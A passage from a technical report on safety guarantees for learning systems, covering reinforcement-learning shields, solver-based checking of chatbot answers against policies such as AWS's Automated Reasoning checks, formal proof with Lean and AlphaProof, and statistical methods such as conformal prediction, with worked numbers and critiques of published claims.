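| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

At speed 2 with five free cells, the shield blocks acceleration even though the collision would not happen until the third step. With six free cells, it permits acceleration, but the driving rule from the earlier chapters requires braking whenever there is a car in front.

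Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of such shields. First, an agent that starts in the winning region always has at least one permitted action. Second, the shield blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the agent does afterwards. Both proofs depend on the abstraction covering everything the real environment can do.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

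### How quickly the game grows

On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent and k moving obstacles have 100^(k+1) joint positions. If each can stay put or move in any of four directions, each joint position has up to 5^(k+1) joint moves.

| Moving obstacles | Joint positions | Joint moves to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 125 million |
| 3 | 100 million | 62.5 billion |

A separate shield for each obstacle would need only 10,000 positions. But the moves that avoid one obstacle may all run into another, so combining the shields can leave the agent with no permitted move.

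A coarse abstraction can keep the game small. In a driving simulation on a 480 × 480 pixel area, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield information only about which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. Computing this shield took 2 seconds, while computing shields for two small grid worlds with precise models took 2 and 0.6 seconds. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python library for computing shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, but explain that it still represents every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

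### Accepting a small risk

If the agent can slip on any tile, a worst-case shield may have to keep it away from much of the grid. A probabilistic shield uses a model with transition probabilities and permits an action if its risk stays below a threshold δ:

risk(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and r(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a later violation, starting from s′.

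The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not the whole run. If an agent takes an independent 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, a shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits every step, but the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava. Both shields allowed few violations and let the agent earn high reward early in training. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

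Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, limit the risk of the whole run by dividing a total risk budget ε among the steps. They train two policies (rules for choosing actions), a reward policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to stay safe. The shield permits an action at step t if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below that step's share of the budget. They state that the whole run is then safe with probability at least 1 − ε. However, their proof omits the backup policy's own risk before the shield first permits an action from the reward policy. That risk can be almost ε, so the conditions as stated guarantee safety only with probability 1 − 2ε.

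They compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the budget among the possible next states. Both had exact models of the environment.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
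| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned a higher return (total reward) than ProbShield on all four tasks. Each method fell short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its more complicated set of actions, which grows with the number of possible next states.

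Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields in 2023, which reweight the agent's choices instead of blocking them. A logic program computes the probability that each action is safe given uncertain sensor readings. The shield multiplies the agent's probability for each action by this number, then rescales the results to sum to one. On the dashcam image used earlier, accelerating is safe with probability 0.08, and the shield raises the probability of "brake" from 0.7 to 0.967, as the semantic probabilistic layer did. The calculation changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so the agent can be trained through it. But the shield rules out an action only if it is certain to be unsafe. In the example, the chance of breaking the rule falls from 28 to 3 per cent, and both figures are correct only if the detector's probabilities are.

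### Looking only a few steps ahead

An online shield computes risk while the agent is running, and only for states reachable within the next few steps. On a grid with an agent and three obstacles, each of the four can reach at most 25 cells within three steps, so there are at most 390,625 joint positions to consider instead of 100 million. Within five steps, each can reach up to 59 cells, which raises the maximum to about 12 million joint positions.

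A shield with a short horizon can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. A shield that looks two steps ahead would let the car accelerate at speed 2 with five free cells. It would detect the collision one step later, when neither action could prevent it. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore assume a horizon long enough to reveal every action that is too risky. They suggest choosing the horizon from knowledge of the environment or increasing it until measured safety is high enough, though measured safety doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

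### Learning the model

All the shields so far need the designer to supply a model of the environment. Without one, the system can estimate transition probabilities from experience and compute the shield from them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the most likely estimates often earns high reward but provides no guarantee and can lead to unsafe behaviour. Its method shields the agent against a range of transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) proposes a safe set from one batch of data and certifies it with another, so that chance patterns in the first batch don't count as evidence of safety.

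A guarantee based on learned probabilities takes a great deal of data. Goodall and Belardinelli prove one that requires a number of visits to each combination of state and action in the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the horizon, ε′ the permitted error, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For the grid with one obstacle, five actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to about 140 billion visits per combination, before any constant factor. The formula allows for environments in which any state can follow any other, so a grid would need far fewer, but the agent also has to collect its data before the guarantee applies. In the experiments, versions of RECREG without an exact model still met the safety requirement in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly in larger state spaces.

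Approximate model-based shielding extends the idea to video games and other environments with too many states to list. Before each action, the shield uses a neural network trained to predict how the environment will develop to simulate possible futures, then averages the predicted violations. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of the risk in the simulated environment, but doesn't correct the network's errors. If the network's prediction is off by up to 1 percentage point at each step, a 15-step risk estimate can be off by 15 points.

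Goodall and Belardinelli tested a neural version of RECREG on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of their rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than both approximate model-based shielding and a method that penalises violations, and kept the violation rate low. These results, averaged over five runs, measure how well the shield worked in the game and do not certify the learned model.

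Learned shields don't necessarily slow training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which applies shields to actions lasting several steps, compared methods on small maps using a single laptop and found similar training times for all of them.

### When an assumption fails

The proof that at least one action is always permitted applies only to worst-case shields that start in the winning region and have a correct model. Probabilistic shields can reach states in which every action exceeds the risk threshold. The software by Pranger and Könighofer then permits the action or actions with the lowest risk. This is a sensible fallback, but the threshold no longer limits the risk, which could be as high as 100%. A user would need to know how often the shield used this fallback.

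A model that leaves out a behaviour is more dangerous. Suppose another vehicle cuts in and reduces the gap from six cells to two while the car is at speed 3. The model allows the gap to shrink only through the car's own movement, so the shield would not have slowed the car earlier. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. This makes sense in the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but in a real car it would switch off protection just after something unexpected happened. A safer implementation would brake when an observation contradicts the model.

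The shield's guarantee also depends on identifying the system's current state correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's library requires the user to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, except in grid worlds where the two match by design. If the sensor reports six free cells when there are five, the shield permits acceleration at speed 2 and the car crashes, even though the model and the computation are correct. If the error is never more than one cell, the designer can subtract one from every reading, but the car will then brake more. If the error has only a statistical bound, the shield's guarantee is also statistical.

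Many experiments avoid the problem of inferring the state from sensor data. When Alshiekh and colleagues applied a shield to Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers from the simulator. The shield worked with this perfect information, but the experiment did not test whether it would work with a camera.

### Faster learning and excessive caution

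An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and a shield can prevent the dangerous ones both during and after training. A shield can also speed up learning. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents found the best policy for the water tank much sooner than unshielded ones. In the driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. On Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

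Part of the gain comes from learning about several actions at once. In one version, the agent ranks its preferred actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can then also update its estimates for the rejected actions. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones found the shortest path.

Pranger and Könighofer found an even clearer benefit in a grid world where an opponent patrols a fixed route and can catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. But their software generates the shield's model from the grid world's definition, so the model is exact. An agent whose shield relied on an inaccurate model could learn more slowly or learn the wrong behaviour.

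The main objection to shields is that they can prevent the agent from doing its job. If a worst-case model lets other cars swerve at any moment, the only safe policy is to stay parked. A proof that the shield blocks no more than necessary doesn't help, because "necessary" is defined relative to that model. Probabilistic shields can also be overcautious. Goodall and Belardinelli describe dividing the risk budget equally among all steps as typically too conservative, since most steps don't need their full share.

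*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding in agents that learn from recorded data. With small datasets, shielded agents avoided unsafe states but never reached the goal, and their reward was just above zero. They still did better than unshielded agents, which often ended up in unsafe states. With larger datasets, both did equally well. Caution was therefore reasonable when data was scarce in these four benchmarks, where unsafe states carried a negative reward. It would be less reasonable in a task where failing to act is harmful.

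### Combining shields with verification before use

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* is a research agenda for computer-controlled physical systems such as cars and drones. It recommends Simplex, an established design that combines a capable learned controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, a monitor, and a mechanism for shielding or switching. The learned controller stays in control only while the monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold.

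In the simplified car, the verified controller would always brake. Before the car goes into use, engineers prove that braking from speed 3 requires three free cells. On the road, the shield replaces any single action that would leave too little room. If an assumption fails, such as when a vehicle cuts in or the distance sensor reports an error, the system switches entirely to the braking controller. Neither step requires a proof about the learned controller.

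In the agenda, verification determines which properties have to hold and supplies the monitor's logic. Testing shows where the learned controller fails in practice and helps set numerical thresholds, such as the level of sensor uncertainty at which to switch. The paper stresses that these thresholds are not formal guarantees. It also notes that a monitor can't check every verified property, because some depend on future events or hidden physical states and others take too long to compute at runtime.

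Verification can also reduce how often the shield runs. As Pranger and Könighofer describe it, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first verifies the agent's network and then activates the shield only in the regions where the network may act unsafely.

The agenda reports no experiments with the complete design. The verified controller can brake safely at speed 3 only if at least three cells are free, so a monitor that detects the danger when two are left switches to it too late.

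## Solvers and proof checkers applied to language-model output

The verifiers, masks and shields described so far start from a rule already written in a formal language. Most rules that organisations follow, such as a refund policy or a traffic law, exist only as ordinary text, as do chatbots' answers about them. In autoformalization, a model, usually a large language model, translates such text into a formal language. A program that contains no neural network can then check the reasoning exactly.

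An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula true. It extends a satisfiability solver to formulas that contain numbers as well as true-or-false symbols. A proof checker, such as Lean's, checks that each step of a finished proof follows from the ones before it.

### From a refund policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe its design. Suppose an airline's policy reads: "Passengers whose flight leaves at least five hours late can claim a refund if they choose not to travel." The pipeline has five steps:

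1. Before the service goes into use, a language model translates the policy into rules and a list of variables. Here it might write refund ⇔ (delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled), which assumes that the policy allows no other refunds.
2. A person can review the rules and try them on examples. This step is optional.
3. A customer writes: "My flight was six hours late, so I stayed at home. Can I have my money back?" The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates the exchange into a premise P, delay = 6 ∧ ¬travelled, and a conclusion C, refund.
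4. The solver searches for a case in which the rule and P hold but C is false, and for a case in which all three hold.
5. ARc returns a verdict, together with the rules or cases that support it. The operator can show the answer to the customer, pass the question to a member of staff, or ask the chatbot to try again.

| What the customer reports, when the chatbot answers "yes" | Is a case with a refund possible? | Is a case without a refund possible? | Verdict |
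|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours late, stayed at home | Yes | No | Valid |
| Six hours late, took the flight | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Six hours late, nothing more | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

If neither case is possible, the customer's facts contradict the rules and the verdict is Impossible. ARc tests for this first, because a contradiction implies every conclusion. Only a verdict of Valid counts as approval.

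In step 1, the model might overlook the words "if they choose not to travel" and write refund ⇔ delay ≥ 5. The solver would then prove that the airline owes a refund to the customer in the second row, who took the flight. The proof would be correct, and any other solver would confirm it, but it would concern a policy that the airline doesn't have. A mistake in step 3 can have the same effect, for example if the model takes "I missed my connection" to mean that the customer never boarded the late flight. Constrained decoding can ensure that a formula is well formed, but not that it means the same as the text.

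Some translation errors can be detected because they make rules conflict. Bayless and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, which first rules out refunds for anyone who doesn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The language model translated the opening rule without the exceptions. When they tested an answer about a passenger the airline had refused to let board, ARc returned "Impossible" and named the two conflicting rules. The missing condition in the five-hour rule would not produce this warning, because it doesn't create a conflict.

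Unlike a second language model, a solver has the advantage of considering every case. In another example, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models judged this answer correct, because the discounted ticket costs $35.75 with tax. The solver found that the visitor could spend $9 on $15 of park credit, accept the smaller discount that comes with using credit, and get in for $35.34. But this total depends on how the model translated the policy's 10 per cent tax on the "final expense". The formula applies the tax to the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee before credit, the same purchase would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right.

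### Approvals that are rarely wrong because they are rare

Bayless and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They used 349 correct answers and 173 incorrect ones. They made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, by deleting a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. The rest came from 14 questions that can't be answered from the documents. They ran ARc three times on each example, for a total of 1,566 decisions. Nobody reviewed the translated policies for this test.

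Their measure of success is

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved) / (all decisions)

ARc's soundness score of 99.2 per cent is a measured rate, not soundness in the logical sense. The score fell short of 100 per cent because ARc approved 13 incorrect answers. ARc also confirmed only 163 of the 1,047 correct answers, leaving 84 per cent unconfirmed.

A service that approved one answer in 40 at random would approve about 13 incorrect answers too, and so reach the same soundness. It would confirm only about 26 correct answers, so ARc does far better than chance, but the soundness figure alone can't show this. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because ARc's customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often any given request ends in a false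 approval. These are some of their results on a slightly larger version of the test:

| Method | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
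| Language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

LINC, an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic for a theorem prover, could not formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. The last column matters most to staff deciding whether to rely on an approval. By that measure, ARc is somewhat more reliable than the judges, but it confirms only about a quarter as many correct answers as the judge with extended reasoning. An and colleagues warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

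Several person-hours of human review and correction of the Ryanair policy raised the share of correct answers confirmed from 25 to 45.5 per cent and reduced false approvals from two to none. The absence of false approvals is weak evidence that the corrected policy is free of errors, because there were only 18 decisions on incorrect answers and about two thirds of the tests were already in use during the corrections.

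AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks three months before the first version of the paper by Bayless and colleagues appeared. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the tests by Bayless and colleagues, the strictest setting detected 15.6 per cent of correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.7 per cent. Only soundness came near 99 per cent. These results don't support the claim as worded, though the announcement doesn't describe the test behind its figure, and "up to" leaves room for a carefully reviewed policy or different data.

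AWS's *Prove it part 2* goes further and states that the system "never asserts something it cannot prove". That is true of the formulas, but each of the 13 false approvals also had a proof.

### What a 95 per cent translator leaves of a proof

If 95 per cent of a system's translations are faithful and its solver never makes a mistake, then of 1,000 answers, 950 receive the right verdict and the other 50 could receive any verdict. If the system approves 200 answers, up to 50 of those approvals, a quarter, could be wrong, and the proofs would not show which. Even with a perfect solver, the system therefore supports only the statistical claim that at most about 5 per cent of all answers receive a wrong verdict, provided that future questions resemble those used to measure the 95 per cent.

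The chance that every translation is faithful also falls as a verdict depends on more of them. If a verdict depends on translations of three policy rules and one exchange, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being faithful, all four are faithful only 81 per cent of the time.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that translates a program, its documentation and the developer's requirement into a language with a mature verifier. It warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification of the original program, because nobody has formally proved that all the translations are correct. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* turns logical symbols into sentences so that a language model can assess them. Badly worded sentences make the system less accurate. They don't affect its soundness or completeness, which depend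 only on logical structure and can hold even if the system often gives wrong answers.

Measuring the 95 per cent is hard because it requires reference formulas known to be right. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) studies the translation of requirements into a temporal logic similar to the one used for shields. Before testing their method, the researchers checked the existing benchmarks for ambiguities and inconsistencies and removed 48.43 per cent of the data. On two strictly filtered sets, *NeuroSTAR* reached accuracies of 96.4 and 100 per cent. For driving laws, the main limitation was vocabulary, the basic true-or-false statements available to the translator. For example, even a perfect translator couldn't express a law about pedestrians using only the four symbols of this report's driving rule.

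### Translators that make the same mistake

ARc tries to catch mistranslations by having three language models separately translate each exchange into formulas. A solver compares what the formulas mean, so "delay ≥ 5" and "¬(delay < 5)" count as the same. Each claim's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default, ARc gives a verdict on a claim only if all three translations support it. Otherwise, it reports an ambiguity and shows an example on which two translations differ.

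This would be a powerful check if the models made their mistakes independently. Three models that each misread 5 per cent of texts would then all misread the same text about once in 8,000 times. If each model still misread 5 per cent of texts, but every model misread the same 2 per cent in the same way and only the remaining errors were independent, all three would fail together on just over 2 per cent of texts, about 160 times as often. Adding more models would hardly reduce that figure.

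The results of An and colleagues suggest that the models' errors were not independent. With one translation, ARc approved 27 of 558 incorrect answers, or 4.8 per cent. If three models had failed independently at that rate, fewer than 0.1 unanimous false approvals would have been expected, but there were 10. One likely reason is that ARc translates the policy only once and repeats only the translation of the exchange. All three models therefore work with the same rules, and a condition missing from a rule is missing for all of them. The models may also misread the same vague pronoun or nested exception. The published figures don't separate these causes.

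In the first version of the paper, requiring agreement removed 51 per cent of the correct approvals and 41 per cent of the incorrect ones, so the share of approvals that were wrong rose from 6.2 to 7.4 per cent. The rise could be due to chance, because there were only 22 false approvals before the requirement and 13 after. Soundness still improved from 98.6 to 99.2 per cent, because ARc approved half as many answers.

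Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation by having a model turn the formula back into ordinary language and then formalize the new text. A formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The researchers evaluate this on two Texas codes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife. They describe agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. A stronger claim would be wrong, because some errors survive the round trip. For example, the faulty rule refund ⇔ delay ≥ 5 would become "passengers get a refund exactly when the flight is at least five hours late", which would be formalized as the same rule, so somebody still has to compare the new sentence with the original policy.

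Repeated attempts can also make a check less reliable. When ARc rejects an answer, it can return the solver's explanation to the chatbot, which then revises the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. Each round also gives an incorrect answer another chance to be approved. In the test by Bayless and colleagues, ARc approved 2.5 per cent of incorrect answers on a single attempt, and ten independent attempts at that rate would let through 22 per cent. When the researchers ran up to ten rounds on the 14 questions that had no answer in the documents, ARc eventually approved an answer to one of them. A language-model judge that needed three agreeing votes approved answers to nine, and three less strict judges each approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that repeated attempts are less likely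 to get an incorrect answer past a solver than past a language model.

### VERAFI: formal rules without a solver

VERAFI, a system for answering questions about company accounts, uses formal rules in a much weaker way. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's autoformalization tools to write more than 80 rules about accounting standards, the requirements of the US financial regulator and basic calculations. One states that a company's current ratio equals its current assets divided by its current liabilities. VERAFI puts such rules into the prompt of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and instructs the model to check its own work against them, but no solver checks the answer.

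| System | Factual correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Document search and language model | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| The same, with calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| The same, with the formal rules in the prompt | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The paper's headline figure, an 81 per cent relative improvement, compares the last row with the first. Nearly all of that gain came from the tools, while the rules added 4.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but for every search method it tested, the share of questions for which the search found a relevant passage is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests there were 21 questions. If the correctness scores rest on the same set, the rules added less than the equivalent of one fully correct answer. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the answers.

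Akinfaderin and Subramanian describe the rules as soft constraints, so in this report's terms VERAFI encourages compliance but does not enforce it. The V in its name stands for "verified", but its guarantee is a measured rate. A solver given the two balance-sheet figures could have checked the current ratio in each answer exactly, but not whether the model had copied those figures from the right year.

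### Mathematics, where people can fix the statement first

Each new question put to a chatbot needs its own translation into a formal language. In mathematics, people can write one statement in a formal language, check it carefully, and then let a computer search for a proof for as long as they like. If Lean's checker accepts the proof, the statement is a theorem, even if the program that found the proof is unreliable.

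AlphaProof couples a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The language model suggests steps in Lean, and successful proofs reinforce the choices that led to them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Together with AlphaGeometry, a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The two systems earned full marks on those four problems and none on the others, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

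DeepMind's search took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems, as Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports. The system had already been trained on millions of problems.

Checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one. Given the factors 83 and 97, a computer can verify that 8,051 is not prime with one multiplication. Without them, it has to search, and for numbers with hundreds of digits no known method on ordinary computers finds the factors in a practical time. The same is true of proofs. A checker follows the steps it is given, so its work depends mainly on the length of the proof and the amount of calculation in each step. A search has to choose among many possible steps at every point. With 10 plausible choices per step, there are 10 billion sequences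 of 10 steps, and AlphaProof uses a neural network to try the promising ones first. A search may also run forever, because no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists.

A search that needs a lot of computation doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a failed search produces no proof rather than a wrong one. It does limit how often the system produces a result, as ARc's conservative checking also does. With ARc, by contrast, reviewing the rules takes more effort than running the checks. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, while a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, a time that An and colleagues attribute to the three translations.

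More recent systems still use a proof checker but search for proofs differently. Marra and colleagues point to agents that combine a general language model with Lean, so that the model can write a proof and revise it using the checker's error messages. Byron Cook, a co-author of both versions of the ARc paper, names the start-ups Axiom Math and Harmonic among the companies developing tools that combine language models with automated reasoning, in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026). The guarantee still depends on the statement that Lean checks, however good the search becomes.

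Translating even an Olympiad problem into a formal statement leaves some room for error. Problem 2 of 2024 asks for all pairs of positive integers that meet a certain condition, and the only such pair is (1, 1). In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), a reader noticed that the formal statement in the AlphaProof paper already contains this answer. The Lean proof establishes that the answer is correct, but not how anyone found it. Leaving the answer out of the statement isn't simple, because "find all pairs" has no direct equivalent in a theorem. A careless translator could write that the set of pairs meeting the condition equals itself, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of that without anyone having identified the pairs.

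## Statistical guarantees from samples

Nobody can prove that a language model translates a policy faithfully, so the translators in the previous chapter had only a measured error rate. A measured rate becomes a statistical guarantee if testers draw their samples independently from a stated source and calculate how far the true rate could be from the measured one. Testers only have to run the system, so the number of samples they need doesn't grow with the size of the network.

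### How many tests a claim needs

If a system fails on a share e of inputs, the probability that n independently drawn inputs produce no failure is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers who see no failure in n tests can therefore claim a failure rate below e with confidence 1 − d if

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ d

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 tests, all of which it must pass. A system that fails once in a thousand inputs would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time. At the same confidence, the number of tests needed for a small failure rate is close to 3 divided by that rate, so a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million tests. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the rate, because going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence takes only 2.3 times as many.

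Manginas and colleagues tested their driving system on about 600 frames. Even a perfect score would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. That bound also assumes that the frames are independent, but frames from the same video are not.

The test count also restarts whenever developers change the system. Suppose they test 20 versions in turn, each with a true failure rate of one in a thousand inputs. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 of its tests, so the chance that at least one version passes is 64 per cent.

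When some tests fail, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured rate p̂ can be from the true rate p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 samples. Estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points takes a hundred times as many, or about 1.8 million. Because the inequality holds for any true rate, it requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare. After 2,995 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the true failure rate, while the zero-failure formula gives 0.1 per cent.

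### Sampling around one image

Randomized smoothing uses samples to certify a single input. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and that answer has a true probability of at least p > ½, then changing the image by a distance less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) cannot alter the smoothed answer. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

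The program has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 fresh copies all give the expected answer, the zero-failure formula puts p above 0.97 with 95 per cent confidence, and the certified length is 1.9σ. If 10,000 copies all give the expected answer, the certified length is 3.4σ. It therefore less than doubles for a hundred times the computation, which has to be repeated for every image.

Smoothing works on networks too large for bound propagation, but it certifies the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original network. It can also require heavy noise. For example, changing all 230,400 values of a dashcam frame by 0.001 gives a change of length 0.48. Certifying the vote against a change of that length with 10,000 copies needs noise with a σ of about 0.14, which makes an image with values from 0 to 1 visibly grainy.

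### From one step to a whole drive

A small chance of failure at each step adds up over a whole run, as it does with a shield's risk threshold. At 0.1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps is 63 per cent. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under two minutes.

Steps are rarely independent, because a network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. If all failures fall in the same few drives, as few as 0.1 per cent of drives are affected. The union bound adds up the chance of failure at each step and requires no assumption about dependence. Here the sum is 100 per cent, which is uninformative as an upper bound because no probability can exceed it.

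To show with the union bound that the chance of failure per drive is below 1 per cent, testers would need to show that the failure rate per step is below 0.001 per cent, which takes 299,572 independently drawn steps without a failure. If they instead count each drive as a single test, they need 299 drives without a failure, or 299,000 steps. The amount of driving is almost the same, but only the drives have to be independent, not the steps within them.

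### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible answers and guarantees how often these sets contain the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. For example, a traffic-light detector might have three labels, "red", "green" and "no light", and a permitted miss rate α of 10 per cent.

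1. Calibration set: collect n labelled images that the network did not see in training, for example 500.
2. Score: for each image, subtract the probability that the network gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Quantile: sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 451st. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. Prediction set: for a new image, include every label whose score would be at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

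If the detector gives "red" 0.55, "no light" 0.40 and "green" 0.05, the set contains "red" and "no light". A cautious controller would brake whenever the set contains "red".

The new image's score, computed with its correct label, is one of 501 scores. If it is equally likely to take any rank among them, it is one of the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90 per cent. This requires only that the 501 examples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from a single source. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network's sets are too large or too haphazard to be useful.

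For a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the calibration set needs at least 999 images. With fewer, the position calculated in step 3 falls beyond the end of the list, and the prediction set has to include every label.

This is only a third of the 2,995 tests needed earlier because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the coverage probability is an average over the calibration data as well as the new input. A particular set of 500 images may therefore give lower coverage than the average. For about 19 out of 20 such sets, the true coverage will be between 87 and 93 per cent.

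### Average coverage and coverage for each kind of image

The 90 per cent is also an average over all kinds of input. If a tenth of the images come from night driving, the sets could contain the right label for 97 per cent of daytime images and only 27 per cent of night images, and the guarantee would still hold. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that sets built with the simple score above tend to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) notes that average coverage may not be enough to make the sets useful in practice.

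Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for every single input except by always returning all the labels, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. Designers can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by calibrating them separately. But of 500 images, only about 50 would come from night driving, and coverage at night could easily be eight percentage points off its target. Designers also have to choose the groups in advance, so separating day from night gives no guarantee for rain.

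### Prediction sets that obey a rule

A neurosymbolic system predicts both symbols and a final answer, and separate prediction sets for the two can contradict each other. In the digit-sum task, the set of digit pairs might be 4 + 7, 4 + 6 and 5 + 7, while the set of totals is 11, 12 and 14. The pair 4 + 6 adds up to 10, which is not in the set of totals, and none of the pairs adds up to 14.

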